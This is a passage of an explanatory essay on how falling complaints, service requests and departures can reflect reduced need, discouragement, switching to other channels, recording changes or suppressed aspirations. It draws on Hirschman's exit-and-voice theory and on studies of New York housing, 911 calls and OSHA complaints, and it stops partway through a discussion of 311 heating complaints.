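# What falling complaints, requests and departures reveal about needs and aspirations

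## What a fall in complaints, requests or departures can mean

Landlords, city agencies, courts and employers count the people who complain, appeal, apply, ask for a service or leave. They usually take a fall in these counts as good news, because it can mean that people have fewer problems. It can also mean that people have given up asking about a problem they still have, or that they no longer think of it as a problem.

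Peabody, an English housing association (a non-profit landlord) with 60,000 homes, received 16,000 repair requests in January 2020 and just under 5,000 in April, according to Brady's *Repairing the COVID-19 backlog*. The figure climbed back to about 12,500 that summer. Leaks and broken boilers still needed mending in the spring, but landlords had put all but the most urgent repairs on hold during the coronavirus lockdown, and tenants had good reason to keep strangers out of their homes. Greg Campbell, a housing consultant, called the unreported jobs a "latent backlog". Meanwhile, customer satisfaction rose at many associations. Neil Watts, Peabody's director of service delivery, put this down to gratitude towards key workers and to the kind of work still going on, because tenants appreciate a mended roof more than a mended tap. A manager who saw only that requests had fallen and satisfaction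 had risen could easily have concluded that the homes were in better repair.

In that case everybody knew about the lockdown. But if a housing office's repair requests drop by 40% over two uneventful years, the cause is much harder to find.

The usual terms for the tenants' choices come from the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. Voice means trying to change a bad situation by speaking up, for example through a complaint or an appeal. Exit means leaving, such as by quitting a job, changing supplier or moving away. Exit is a cruder signal than voice. Tufts University's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, a short summary of the book, gives the example of people who leave a group, who may have a complaint or may just have moved to a new community. Silence means neither asking nor leaving, whatever the reason. It leaves nothing to count, and it can come from a contented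 tenant or a frightened one.

### Seven explanations for the same fall

The welcome explanation is that need has fallen. A need here is a problem or shortfall that the service exists to address, whether or not the person who has it would name it. New Yorkers report rats through 311, the city's line for non-emergency requests. The New York City Department of Sanitation announced that reported sightings had fallen year on year for 12 straight months, by more than 20% overall. It linked the fall to a rule requiring small residential buildings to put their trash in sealed bins, and said that the decline "proves that a cleaner city IS possible". Human Progress' *New York City Reports Fewer Rat Sightings* (2026), quoting Bloomberg, gives a further drop of 22% in the first seven months of 2026.

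A fall in reported sightings doesn't by itself prove that there are fewer rats, but New York also has inspectors. In four heavily infested zones, they visit every property twice a year, whether or not anyone has complained. The NYC Health Department's *Rat Mitigation Zone Report* compares the first halves of 2024 and 2025. In the Brooklyn zone, the share of first inspections that ended in an order to clean up fell from 27% to 18%, while rodent complaints fell from 946 to 761. In Harlem, that share fell from 21% to 14% and complaints fell from 2,301 to 2,133, although complaints filed as rat sightings rose from 849 to 933. Some of the inspections followed complaints, so the two measures are not fully independent. Still, together they are much better evidence of fewer rats than complaints alone.

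A count can also fall because the people with the need have left. According to City Limits, a New York news site, the city's public housing system relocates families more efficiently than it fixes their apartments. When a family moves out of a broken apartment, its requests about that apartment stop even though nothing has been fixed.

Others stay but are discouraged, meaning they still want something but don't ask because asking seems useless, dangerous or too much trouble. Asking can put a tenant's home at risk. According to the Milwaukee Neighborhood News Service, many tenants will not report poor conditions because they fear retaliation or because the city might condemn the building. Other reasons are more ordinary. Shaquana Boykin, a tenant and organiser in Brooklyn, told City Limits that public housing residents often find their repair tickets ignored, and that filing one by phone can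 take hours. Even sensible advice may discourage some complaints. In *Rat complaints and NYC's rat problem*, the NYC Health Department tells residents that a new complaint about a recently inspected property will not trigger another inspection, and that they can look up whether complaining will help. Someone who checks and decides not to complain is no longer counted but still has rats.

Some people do not know that they can ask. The English Housing Ombudsman, who investigates tenants' complaints against social landlords, has increased landlords' obligations to make residents aware of the complaints process, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Housing Ombudsman upholds two thirds of investigations into complaint handling*. This suggests that some residents did not know about the process.

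People may also have got used to the problem. When New York's rat complaints for May 2023 were roughly 15% lower than a year earlier, Michael Parsons, who studies urban rodents, told Gothamist (*Rat complaints in NYC fell 15% vs. a year ago*, 2023) that a newcomer to a neighbourhood might be more likely to report rats than a long-term resident who is used to them. This is similar to, but milder than, aspiration suppression, in which people's circumstances or an institution lower what they want or think possible, so that they no longer see a lack.

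The two remaining explanations have nothing to do with how people feel. Channel switching means taking the same need to another office, company or person, so that it disappears from only one count. City Limits reported that a 2021 New York law lets public housing tenants send repair requests to 311 instead of the housing authority's own service centre. Each tenant who does this lowers the number of calls to that centre, even though the need for repairs hasn't changed.

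In a recording change, an organisation changes what it counts while people behave as before. In January 2013 the New York City Housing Authority reported a backlog of more than 420,000 work orders, and by April 2015 it reported 120,730 open orders. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Housing Authority’s Maintenance and Repair* (2015) traced at least part of the reported improvement to changes in how staff categorised and closed orders, rather than to faster repairs. Those figures count unfinished jobs, not incoming requests, but classification can also affect the number of incoming complaints. Under the Housing Ombudsman's *Complaint Handling Code FAQs*, landlords may treat some expressions of dissatisfaction as service requests, and an issue can become a complaint once it needs substantial further enquiries or the resident asks for it to be treated as one.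 A landlord can therefore record fewer complaints by classifying more cases as service requests, even if residents are no more satisfied.

### One count and three unknowns

All seven explanations fit into a simple identity:

recorded requests = people with a need × asking rate × share recorded

The asking rate is the share of people with a need who ask, through any channel. The share recorded is the share of those who ask whose requests appear in the count. For simplicity, each person asks at most once. Falling need and the departure of people in need both lower the first term in the formula, the number of people with a need. Discouragement, ignorance of the service and aspiration suppression lower the asking rate, while channel switching and recording changes lower the share recorded.

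Suppose that 1,000 tenants have something that needs repair, 40% of them ask, and the office records every request. The office then has 400 requests. Two years later it has 240, the 40% drop imagined earlier. Any of these situations would produce that number:

| What happened | People with a need | Asking rate | Share recorded | Recorded requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 40% | 100% | 400 |
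| Need fell | 600 | 40% | 100% | 240 |
| Fewer people asked | 1,000 | 24% | 100% | 240 |
| Requests went elsewhere or off the books | 1,000 | 40% | 60% | 240 |
| Need grew and asking collapsed | 1,200 | 20% | 100% | 240 |

The last row is the most uncomfortable because the homes have become worse, yet the graph looks the same as when they have become better. Real cases are likely to be mixtures, and a factor can fall to zero. Brady reports that Karbon Homes, a landlord in Newcastle, took no new cases for three weeks during the pandemic. In those weeks, the state of its homes did not affect the number of new cases.

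The same applies to departures, except that the relevant group is people with reason to leave rather than people with a need. A fall in resignations is equally consistent with a firm having become a better place to work and with its staff having nowhere else to go.

Statisticians call this the benchmark problem. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, describe it for city service requests, and note that it also turns up in criminal justice and healthcare. They prove that nobody can separate the rate at which problems occur from the rate at which residents report them if the data leave out repeat reports of the same problem. (Their own method depends on those repeats.)

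The asking rate also varies enough in practice to matter. After allowing for the type of incident, Liu and colleagues found that residents of downtown Manhattan reported problems with street trees at three times the rate of residents of Queens. In their model, reports of a problem arrive at random, at an average rate λ, for the time T that the problem lasts. The chance that anyone reports it is 1 − e^(−λT). Suppose λT is 0.5 in one neighbourhood and 1.5 in another. Residents would report 39% of problems in the first and 78% in the second, so the first could have twice as many damaged trees and still produce the same number of reported incidents.

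A separate measure of need would resolve much of the uncertainty about what a fall means, but such measures are scarce. *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (2025) uses 9.6 million resident reports from New York covering 139 types of incident, but has inspection ratings for only five of those types.

### Discouraged people and people who no longer see a lack

Among the causes of a lower asking rate, discouragement and aspiration suppression are the hardest to tell apart, and confusing them has consequences. The Milwaukee tenants are a case of discouragement. They know their homes are unsafe and want repairs, but they keep quiet because they would rather live in a bad apartment than be homeless.

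The best-known example of aspiration suppression comes from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development*. Nussbaum talked with women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, in India, who were severely malnourished and whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government consciousness-raising programme arrived, she writes, they apparently felt no anger about this and did not consider themselves malnourished or their surroundings unhealthy. Afterwards, they saw the long-standing lack of clean water as a shortage, and they went to the local government to demand clean water, electricity and a health visitor.

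Philosophers call the result of such lowering an adaptive preference, a preference formed by adjusting to limited options. *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, by Ingrid Robeyns on LibreTexts, sets out their disagreements about the details. Jon Elster describes an unconscious process, like that of the fox in the fable who cannot reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Serene Khader adds a standard from outside the person's mind: the preference must conflict with basic flourishing, have formed in conditions bad for flourishing, and be one we do not think the person would have formed in better conditions. Khader also warns observers against mistaking a lack of options for a state of mind.

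A survey can detect discouragement but may miss suppression. If the Milwaukee tenants are asked whether anything is wrong with their homes and whether they reported it, they will answer "yes" and "no", at least if they trust the interviewer, so their unmet need can be measured. If Nussbaum is right about the women in Andhra Pradesh, they would have answered "no" to the first question before the programme, and they would have been counted with people who have enough to eat. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (1981), by the legal scholars Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, divides the development of a dispute into naming (perceiving an injury), blaming (turning it into a grievance) and claiming. The tenants stop before claiming, while the women had not yet reached naming. Safer and easier ways to complain would help the tenants but do little for people who see nothing to complain about.

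Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, disputes that the women's preferences had really changed. Baber argues that a preference is a disposition to choose, given adequate information, and that one can have it without feeling any craving. Someone who has never heard of Sanskrit may still prefer it to Spanish, in that they would choose it if they knew about it. On this view, the women preferred clean water from the beginning but lacked information about their options. Baber makes a similar point about Jayamma, a brick-kiln worker who did not protest when women earned less than men for heavier work. Nussbaum thinks Jayamma had no sense of being wronged. Baber thinks she had judged her chances correctly, would eagerly take a better job, and saw no use in being upset about one that was not on offer. If Baber is right, this is a case of discouragement.

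Baber's reading of Jayamma seems at least as plausible as Nussbaum's, and the published facts are not enough to show which is right. Even if Baber is right, complaint counts remain hard to interpret, because a woman who does not know that clean water is possible will tell a survey she has nothing to report, though she would choose it if she knew.

### Rises are ambiguous too

Each factor in the identity can also rise. Enquiries and complaints to the Housing Ombudsman rose by 104% in 2021-22, and formal investigations by 88%. According to Local Government Lawyer, the ombudsman said a key reason was the adoption of a universal definition of a complaint, along with deadlines that brought cases through faster. The ombudsman has also announced a 474% rise in complaints about repairs and pointed to "clear and consistent failings" by landlords. The failings may well be real, but the percentage does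 not measure how much worse repairs have become, because it also depends on how many tenants know about the ombudsman and how landlords classify what tenants tell them.

According to the NYC Health Department, complaints in the Bronx zone of New York's rat programme rose between the first halves of 2024 and 2025, while the share of first inspections ending in a clean-up order fell from 30% to 26%. Rising expectations can also increase complaints when conditions haven't worsened. Felstiner, Abel and Sarat suggest that richer consumers are more dissatisfied with their purchases because they expect more, not because they buy worse goods.

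An unexplained rise in one year also makes a fall the next year hard to interpret. Rat complaints were lower in 2023, but Pedro Frisneda of the city's health department told Gothamist that the better question was why they had been so high in 2022. Frisneda's explanations included warmer weather and the return to in-person work. The May 2023 figure was close to that of May 2021.

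## What exit-and-voice theory predicts about silence

Hirschman's book is about organisations whose quality is declining. He wanted to know which customers or members would leave, which would speak up, and whether managers would learn of the problem in time to fix it. Part of his answer is that complaints can fall because quality has got worse.

The idea came from Nigeria's state railways. According to The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman*, businesses quickly gave up on the railways and shipped their cargo by truck. The government subsidised the railways, so managers didn't much mind the lost revenue. The customers with the most reason to demand better trains had left, and their departure put little pressure on anyone who could have improved the service. Adelman's *Listen Closely* reports that Hirschman's 1966 field notes from Nigeria were full of farmers complaining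 about freight rates and merchants complaining about tax collectors. These complaints made little difference to the hopeful study he published, and civil war broke out soon afterwards.

### How complaints can fall as a school gets worse

In Hirschman's account, people put up with small or occasional lapses. When quality declines enough to notice, they can leave or speak up. Leaving is simple if there is somewhere else to go. Speaking up is more informative, but it takes time and can bring reprisals, and any improvement also benefits the people who kept quiet. Loyal customers, meaning those attached to their current provider, complain first and leave only if nothing changes.

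The people who care most about quality are often both the most likely to complain and the first to leave. Hirschman's example was an American public school whose most demanding parents move their children to private schools. Simmons, in *Book review*, restates the claim for public services generally: when exit is easier, the richest and most articulate users leave, and the service then deteriorates.

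Suppose a school has 200 demanding families and 800 others. The school gets worse twice, and each time some of the demanding families leave.

| | Demanding families (share complaining) | Other families (share complaining) | Complaints | Families who left that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 200 (50%) | 800 (5%) | 140 | 0 |
| After the first decline | 50 (60%) | 800 (8%) | 94 | 150 |
| After the second decline | 20 (70%) | 800 (9%) | 86 | 30 |

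Both kinds of family become more likely to complain as the school gets worse, but complaints fall by more than a third. Complaints per remaining family also fall, from 14% to about 10%. In the second year departures drop too, from 150 to 30, because most of the families willing and able to leave have already gone. A head teacher who compared only the last two rows would see fewer complaints and departures, even though the school had just got worse again.

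These figures are invented, and the result depends on the families most likely to complain being the ones who left. If all families had been equally likely to complain, an 18% rise in complaining among those who stayed would have kept total complaints from falling after the first 150 departures.

### Easier exit, closed exit and unanswered complaints

If quality is poor and stays poor, making it easier to leave should increase departures and reduce complaints, since people who can walk away have less reason to argue. But Hirschman also saw a case for complaints rising, because a complaint carries more weight when the person making it could leave. His later dictionary entry, *Exit and voice* (Hirschman, 2008), suggests that parents who had kept quiet out of powerlessness or fear might speak up for the first time once they had vouchers to spend at another school. So the theory gives a fairly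 firm prediction about departures and a weak one about complaints.

When people can't leave, departures stop whatever they think of the service. Managers can then learn of discontent only through voice, so complaints should rise if complaining is safe and seems worth the effort. Often it is unsafe or seems not worth the effort. Hirschman later described getting the right mix of exit and voice as, in a sense, a problem of the rich. He thought that, historically, both had more often been scarce despite "many reasons for discontent and unhappiness", largely because those in power had repressed them.

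Hirschman's entry also uses the political scientist Guillermo O'Donnell's distinction between vertical voice, which is what people say to the authorities, and horizontal voice, which is what they say to one another. Only the most frightening regimes suppress horizontal voice. Elsewhere, tenants who have stopped writing to the landlord probably still complain to one another, and an opinion poll can pick up some of these complaints.

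Exit-and-voice theory predicts that people whose complaints go unanswered will leave if they can and fall silent if they can't. As Adelman puts it, people who shout and find nobody listening eventually get fed up and check out. Complaints then fall because people have learned that the organisation won't respond.

Departures can also fall because voice works. Hirschman cites research by the economists Richard Freeman and James Medoff, who found that trade unions reduce staff turnover and argued that they do so partly by taking workers' grievances to management.

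A fall in complaints is therefore a warning if departures rise, but if departures also fall, it is hard to interpret without knowing how easily people could have left. American mobile phone customers have several companies to choose from, and ACSI's customer satisfaction report *Telecommunications customers reprice their expectations* (2026) finds that customers of the top-rated companies are complaining less and rating call quality much higher. In this case the fall in complaints probably reflects a real improvement, though a survey of a company's customers misses those who have already left.

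In 1974 the political scientist Brian Barry pointed out that Hirschman's scheme missed some of people's options. They make two decisions, whether to leave and whether to speak, so they can also speak up and leave, or stay and say nothing. Hirschman had used loyalty to explain why people stay, a concept Barry called an "equation-filler".

### Whether people who cannot leave have any power

Some later theorists think that voice is useless without the option of exit. In a 2017 model by the political scientists William Clark, Matt Golder and Sona Golder, a government takes something from a citizen, who can leave, protest or accept the loss. The government gives way only if it needs the citizen and the citizen could credibly leave. Their example is Sweden's Wallenberg family, which controlled 40% of the country's stock market. Even Social Democratic governments kept taxes on invested capital low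 because the family could have taken its money abroad, so the Wallenbergs didn't need to complain. On this view, silence can come from the most powerful citizens, who get what they want in advance, or from the least powerful, whom the government would ignore.

Leonard Schoppa, also a political scientist, objects that this leaves out most of politics. The model assumes that citizens are already organised and that the government knows exactly how its policies affect them. Schoppa drops both assumptions. People with no way out have the strongest reason to organise, and they are more likely to have the long-standing ties with neighbours that make organising possible. When a ruler raises the price of water, for example, nobody can stop drinking it, so a few protests can quickly become many. The ruler also learns from those first protests how the policy affects people. A government that wants to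 stay in office, or just to keep collecting taxes, may back down long before anyone threatens to overthrow it.

Schoppa concludes that organisations respond best when leaving is either very easy or impossible. In between, leaving is too difficult for most people, but the possibility of leaving still weakens collective protest. A town with two or three hospitals might be in this position. If Schoppa is right, giving people a little more choice could reduce complaints without improving the service or producing many departures.

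This is a good reply to the claim that only easy exit gives people power, but the dip in the middle is a conjecture. Schoppa derives it from theories of collective action and calls for experiments to test it. The argument also depends on protest being reasonably safe. Many people with no way out have stayed silent for a very long time, as Hirschman later acknowledged.

### When a firm chooses how hard it is to complain

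The organisation that receives complaints often determines how hard it is to complain. Liang (2013), in *Exit and Voice*, compares two low-cost airlines. Ryanair accepted complaints only by letter or fax to its Dublin headquarters, while Southwest had an online form, a postal address and a phone number. Fewer complaints to Ryanair would therefore not have shown that its passengers were happier.

Liang's model has one firm and two customers. The service is bad with probability p. Each customer forms a private impression of it, which is right with probability q (more than one half). The customer then complains at a cost D, keeps quiet at no cost, or leaves for an alternative worth ω. The firm sets D beforehand. Good service is worth 1 to a customer who stays, and bad service is worth 0. The firm can pay F for a repair that guarantees good service to both customers, whoever complained. It earns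 V from each customer it keeps.

If the firm never acts on complaints, nobody will pay to make one. A dissatisfied customer just compares ω with the chance that the service is good after all, which is

(1 − p)(1 − q) / [(1 − p)(1 − q) + pq].

With the values in Liang's numerical example, p = 0.5 and q = 0.8, that chance is 0.2. Dissatisfied customers leave if the alternative is worth more than 0.2 and otherwise stay. The firm receives no complaints in either case.

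Now suppose the firm acts on a single complaint. Complaining works, but each dissatisfied customer would rather the other one went to the trouble. Unless D is very low or very high, the model settles into an equilibrium, a situation in which nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour. In it, each dissatisfied customer complains with probability

c = [(1 − D)((1 − p)(1 − q) + pq) − (1 − p)(1 − q)] / (pq²).

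In the example this comes to 1.25 − 1.5625D, for D between 0.16 and 0.8, so fewer dissatisfied customers complain when complaining is harder.

The firm wants some of this silence. When one customer is unhappy and the other is content, their impressions cancel out and a repair isn't worth its cost, but the firm has promised to act on even one complaint. Making it harder to complain avoids some of these wasted repairs, and in exchange the firm is willing to miss some real faults. With V = 1 and F = 1.1, the firm does best by setting D at 0.198, at which point 94% of dissatisfied customers complain.

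That is far from the silence the model is meant to explain. Liang cites a marketing textbook's claim that as many as 95% of dissatisfied customers never tell the company. But the result is very sensitive to the cost of repairs. If F is 1.5 instead of 1.1, the same formulas give a D of about 0.55 and a complaint rate of about 38%, as long as the alternative isn't too attractive. The service is just as likely to be bad, but complaints fall by more than half because repairs are more expensive and the firm has made complaining harder.

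Customers may also keep quiet because they expect others to. Suppose the firm acts only if two customers complain or one leaves. If each of two customers expects the other to keep quiet, neither has a reason to complain. In the example, if the alternative is worth less than 0.2 and D is between 0.16 and 0.64, there is one equilibrium in which every dissatisfied customer complains and another in which none do. So two groups with the same service and complaints procedure could have complaint rates of 100% and zero among dissatisfied customers, only because their members expect different things of each other.

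Liang also finds that firms are likely to make complaining harder than is best for society, because they ignore the burden that complaining puts on customers. The model is very simple, and it assumes that the firm announces a rule for acting on complaints and sticks to it, which Liang admits firms rarely do. The model shows that widespread silence can be a rational response to bad service, but Liang doesn't test it on data, so it doesn't show how often this is the case.

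### Doctors, telephones and airlines

The doctors' services experiment in *Testing Hirschman's exit, voice, and loyalty model* (James and John, 2021) is one of the few randomised tests of Hirschman's theory. The paper draws two rival predictions from his book. The simpler one is that people complain most when they have no alternative, and less with each alternative they gain. The other is that complaints need some threat of exit behind them, so people complain most when they have exactly one alternative.

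In July 2018, 1,528 adults in the UK read about a family doctors' practice that had been outstanding but had declined sharply, which an independent inspector had confirmed. James and John randomly assigned them to be told that there were zero, one or four other practices within five miles. Participants answered questions, on scales from 0 to 10, about complaining alone or with other patients.

The number of alternatives made no significant difference to either kind of complaint or to how effective people thought complaining would be. With about 500 people in each group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.18 standard deviations, so a large effect in this scenario is unlikely. There was a hint of an effect among Londoners, who may be more used to having a choice of practice, but it came from an exploratory analysis.

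James and John rightly say that they have not refuted Hirschman. Nobody in the study had to write a letter, wait for a reply or face an offended doctor. Those burdens are central to the theory, and people who only imagine complaining mostly avoid them. The experiment is also a weak test of Schoppa's argument, since people answering an online survey have no neighbours to organise with.

The second stage produced much larger effects. James and John told a random half of the participants that the practice had accepted that its service had declined and was working to improve it, and told the other half that it had not responded. The response raised satisfaction by 3.3 points. Among the 1,022 people who had an alternative, it lowered the intention to leave by 1.13 points. The practice had only promised to do better, so if real patients behave the same way, a well-written apology could reduce departures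 and raise satisfaction scores before anyone receives better care.

Departures from doctors' practices are a poor guide to quality. James and John cite surveys of patients who had changed practice, in which only 13.9% said they moved because they were dissatisfied.

Studies of real complaints give Hirschman more support. Beard, Macher and Mayo (2015), in *Can you hear me now?*, published in the Journal of Law and Economics, studied complaints about American local telephone service made to the national regulator, the Federal Communications Commission, from 1996 to 2006, when competition was growing. An earlier version, *Market Structure, Quality and Consumer Behavior*, shows that in theory more competition could either raise or lower complaints. The data gave considerable support to Hirschman's conjecture that people complain less when they can switch more easily. So if complaints to a regulator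 fall as new companies arrive, there are at least two possible explanations. Service may have improved, or unhappy customers may be switching companies instead of complaining.

Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman, in *Exit Tweets and Loyalty*, found a similar pattern in tweets to major US airlines. People tweeted at an airline more when its flights ran late, and the increase was larger in markets where that airline operated a large share of the flights. The airlines were also more likely to reply to customers in those markets. Gans and colleagues argue that an airline with few competitors earns more profit from each customer, so it has more to lose if one leaves and more reason to offer something in return for a complaint.

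This may also help explain why the British experiment found no effect. If people complain when they expect an answer, the number of alternatives affects complaints mainly by changing that expectation. In the experiment, the number of alternatives did not noticeably change how effective people thought complaining would be, so they had little reason to complain more or less. This is only one possible reading, since the studies also differ in country, industry and method.

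### Quiescence and acquiescence

Everyone in these models and scenarios knows, or at least suspects, that the service is bad. Liang's customers form an impression of it, and James and John told their participants about the decline. Real people who stay silent may be less aware that a service is bad.

In *Employee silence*, Pinder and Harlos (2001) study employees who say nothing after their employer has treated them unjustly. They reject the common assumption that silence just means passive agreement, and distinguish two forms of silence by what employees do, feel and think. In quiescence, employees are unhappy and know that things could be different, but deliberately hold back, often out of fear. In acquiescence, they have resigned themselves to the situation, take it for granted and are barely aware of any alternative. Quiescent employees might therefore speak up if it became safe, while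 acquiescent employees would first have to see that the situation could change.

Quiescence is a form of discouragement. Acquiescence is close to aspiration suppression but not identical, because an acquiescent employee may still remember the injustice and only have stopped expecting anything better. Neither quiescent nor acquiescent employees file grievances or quit, so the personnel department's records look the same for both.

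Exit-and-voice theory can't distinguish these employees using the counts, because it takes what people want as given and predicts what they will do from what they stand to lose or gain. It does suggest an experiment in which complaining is made safer to see who speaks up. Quiescent employees would probably come forward, while contented and acquiescent ones would not. But some quiescent employees may stay silent too, if they doubt that anyone will act or are waiting for a colleague to go first, as in Liang's model. The theory also doesn't predict how long someone can hold back a complaint before they stop thinking of it as one.

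## Comparing requests with a separate measure of need

Exit-and-voice theory suggests why people might stop complaining, but it can't show whether a particular fall in complaints means the problem has eased. That requires a benchmark, which is a measure of the problem that doesn't rely on people reporting it. If complaints fall and the benchmark doesn't, people are reporting their problems less often or taking them elsewhere.

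### Police calls after George Floyd's murder

Many American cities have microphones on buildings that detect and locate gunfire, whether or not anybody calls the police. In *Community Engagement with Law Enforcement after High-Profile Acts of Police Violence*, Ang, Bencsik and colleagues (2025) used the detected shots as a benchmark for calls to 911, the American emergency number. They divided the number of calls by the number of detected shots in 13 cities, and named the result the call-to-shot ratio.

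Desmond, Papachristos and Kirk (2016) concluded that people in Milwaukee's Black neighbourhoods called 911 less after police officers there beat a man named Frank Jude. Zoorob (2020) reassessed that conclusion and found no effect. This earlier dispute was only about the number of calls, so settling it would not have shown whether crime or reporting had changed.

Ang, Bencsik and colleagues' 2023 draft of the paper covers 12.1 million calls to the police and 55,523 detected shots in 2020, all from neighbourhoods within range of the microphones. On 25 May that year the Minneapolis police officer Derek Chauvin murdered George Floyd, and footage of the killing set off protests across the country. Calls had been climbing back towards their pre-pandemic level, but they fell by nearly 25% in the weeks after the murder. Detected shots more than doubled, so the ratio of calls to shots fell by over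 half and stayed low until the end of the year. A police chief looking only at calls might have concluded that the city had become safer.

The ratio fell in nearly all the cities, and by at least as much in mostly white neighbourhoods as in mostly Black and Hispanic ones. When Ang and colleagues adjusted for existing trends, the time people spent at home during the pandemic and the number of calls on the same date in 2019, the estimated fall was smaller but still over 30%.

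The microphones can register fireworks or a backfiring car as a gunshot, and fireworks were common that summer. To test whether such errors explained the falling ratio, Ang and colleagues left out the Fourth of July and New Year, and then replaced detected shots with the number of people killed or injured by guns. The ratio fell even further.

Another possibility was that the police had pulled back, so residents saw less point in calling. Average response times changed little after the murder, but Ang and colleagues had response times for only three cities (Cincinnati, New York and Richmond, California). When they removed records generated by officers, for example through traffic stops, the ratio still fell by over half.

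The ratio fell by more than half both in neighbourhoods where it was high in 2019 and in those where it was low. This is evidence against the third worry, that the overall ratio fell only because the extra gunfire happened mainly in places where people had never called much, rather than because anyone changed their behaviour.

### How much less willing people were to call

These checks don't address a more basic problem, which is that most 911 calls have nothing to do with gunfire. There were more than 200 calls for every detected shot. If shootings doubled and people went on reporting every crime exactly as before, total calls would hardly change, so the ratio of calls to detected shots would fall by nearly half.

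Ang and colleagues used total calls because cities classify calls differently and because they wanted to capture willingness to report crime in general. They also tried several alternatives. The table below gives the average difference between the 73 days before the murder and the 73 days after it, as a share of the average over the whole period.

| Calls counted | Divided by | Fall in the ratio |
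|---|---|---|
| All police calls | People killed or injured by guns | 75% |
| All police calls | Detected shots | 63% |
| Calls from the public only | Detected shots | 57% |
| All police calls | Detected shots plus automatic burglar and bank alarms | 31% |
| Calls about shots fired | Detected shots | 22% |

The last row compares calls and incidents of the same kind, and it shows the smallest fall. Calls about gunfire rose for about four weeks during the protests and then dropped quickly. Ang and colleagues put the net reduction at nearly 50% on this measure too, but the average reduction over the first 73 days is much smaller. People fairly clearly became less willing to call, since total calls fell while shootings and gun injuries rose, but it is much less clear that their willingness fell by half.

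Ang and colleagues also compared the ratio of calls to shots with people's views of the police. In the first ten weeks of 2020, cities where more people had an unfavourable view of the police had fewer calls per shot, but views of the police had almost no relation to the number of calls per resident. They take this as a sign that the ratio measures trust and raw call volume doesn't. But if calls per resident are about the same everywhere, the ratio varies between cities mainly because the number of shots does, and the comparison may show only that people think less of the police in cities with more gunfire. Comparing the same city from week to week is a better test, and in that comparison the link was in the expected direction but very small.

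The best evidence about motives comes from the National Crime Victimization Survey, which asks a large sample of Americans about crimes against them, whether they told the police and, if not, why. Among nearly 23,000 incidents between January 2019 and August 2021, the share that victims didn't report because they doubted the police rose by about 1.5 percentage points after the murder, from a little over 8%. These doubts included fear of harassment and the belief that the police would be ineffective or wouldn't think the crime important. The share that victims didn't report because the matter was private or minor stayed the same.

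This supports the idea that mistrust kept some people from calling. But a fall of 1.5 reports per 100 crimes is far too small to explain a 25% drop in calls, unless witnesses and passers-by reacted much more strongly than victims did.

The effect seems to depend on how many people hear of a killing. In Milwaukee and Minneapolis, the two cities with data going back far enough, the ratio also fell sharply after a police officer killed Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri, in 2014. Ang and colleagues found no such fall across their cities after five lesser-known killings in 2019. The ratio did not recover when a jury convicted Chauvin in April 2021.

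### Safety complaints and injuries at work

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces workplace safety rules. In 2016 it inspected fewer than 1% of the eight million workplaces it regulated, so it relies partly on workers to tell it where the dangers are. A complaint usually leads to an inspection, as does any accident that kills a worker or hospitalizes at least three. The law requires employers to report these accidents.

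Grittner and Johnson (2020), in *Complaint-Driven Enforcement of Labor Regulations*, used accidents as a benchmark for complaints. They counted inspections prompted by complaints and by accidents in agriculture, construction and manufacturing from 2001 to 2016, and used census surveys to estimate the Hispanic share of workers in each industry and county. In general, complaints were more common where serious accidents had been more common the year before. But where more of the workers were Hispanic, accidents were more common and complaints were rarer.

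Hispanic workers may have had good reason to avoid a government safety office. In July 2005, immigration agents posing as OSHA officials summoned construction workers at an air force base in Goldsboro, North Carolina, to a mandatory safety meeting and arrested those who were in the country illegally. Complaints then dropped substantially at North Carolina workplaces with many Hispanic workers and barely changed at those with few.

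Because that was only one event in one state, Grittner and Johnson ran a stronger test using Secure Communities, a federal programme that checked the fingerprints of everyone booked into a local jail against immigration records. It started in Harris County, Texas, in October 2008 and reached every county by January 2013. OSHA had no part in the programme, but the programme made any contact with the government look riskier. Counties joined at different times, so Grittner and Johnson could compare changes in complaints between counties that had joined and those that hadn't yet, and between industries with more and fewer Hispanic workers.

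They estimate that the programme reduced complaints by at least 18% and increased serious injuries by 16% to 30%. Both figures compare an entirely Hispanic workforce with one with no Hispanic workers, and few real workforces are close to either extreme. If the effect grows in proportion to the Hispanic share, a workforce that is 30% Hispanic would make about 5% fewer complaints and have 5% to 9% more injuries.

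Some employers probably fail to report accidents, but that can't easily explain why recorded injuries rose, since underreporting would lower the count. Grittner and Johnson also checked that their findings weren't due to counties near the Mexican border joining the programme early, or to the programme spreading during a deep recession.

They suggest that employers noticed workers were complaining less. An employer who expects no complaints also expects fewer inspections and fines, and so has less reason to spend money on safety. Three findings support this. Inspectors found more safety violations at the affected workplaces. Employers had not replaced Hispanic workers with inexperienced new hires, a change that could itself have caused accidents. Where a union represented the workers, the programme had no effect on complaints or injuries, probably because a union can help workers complain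 anonymously. Grittner and Johnson again conclude in a later version, *When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide* (2021), that employers' cuts to safety fit the evidence best.

This is a real case in which need grew while complaints collapsed, the most troubling of the possible explanations for a falling count. It also complicates the identity for recorded requests. Workers had more to complain about partly because they had stopped complaining, so need and the asking rate were not independent.

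### Heat and hot water in New York

Most services can't check requests against microphones or compulsory accident reports. Many have inspectors, but inspections are a poor benchmark if inspectors only go where people complain. *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* deals with this by discarding every inspection that followed a 311 report. For rats, the remaining inspections are of randomly chosen blocks. No similar inspections exist for heating. New York's housing inspectors mostly check a building's heat after a tenant has called, so they are likely to miss a cold building where nobody calls.

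Boxer, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Reporting Bias in 311 Complaint Data*, tried to estimate unreported problems by comparing similar buildings. They used 1.6 million complaints about heat and hot water from October 2010 to May 2018, limited to the months when landlords must provide heating.

Their first method looks for buildings that had a problem and made no calls at all. It assumes that a building's physical features, such as its age, depth and lack of a basement, affect the chance of a heating problem. The make-up of the neighbourhood then affects the chance, a, that any one household calls about it. In a building with u homes, the chance that at least one household calls is

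1 − (1 − a)^u.

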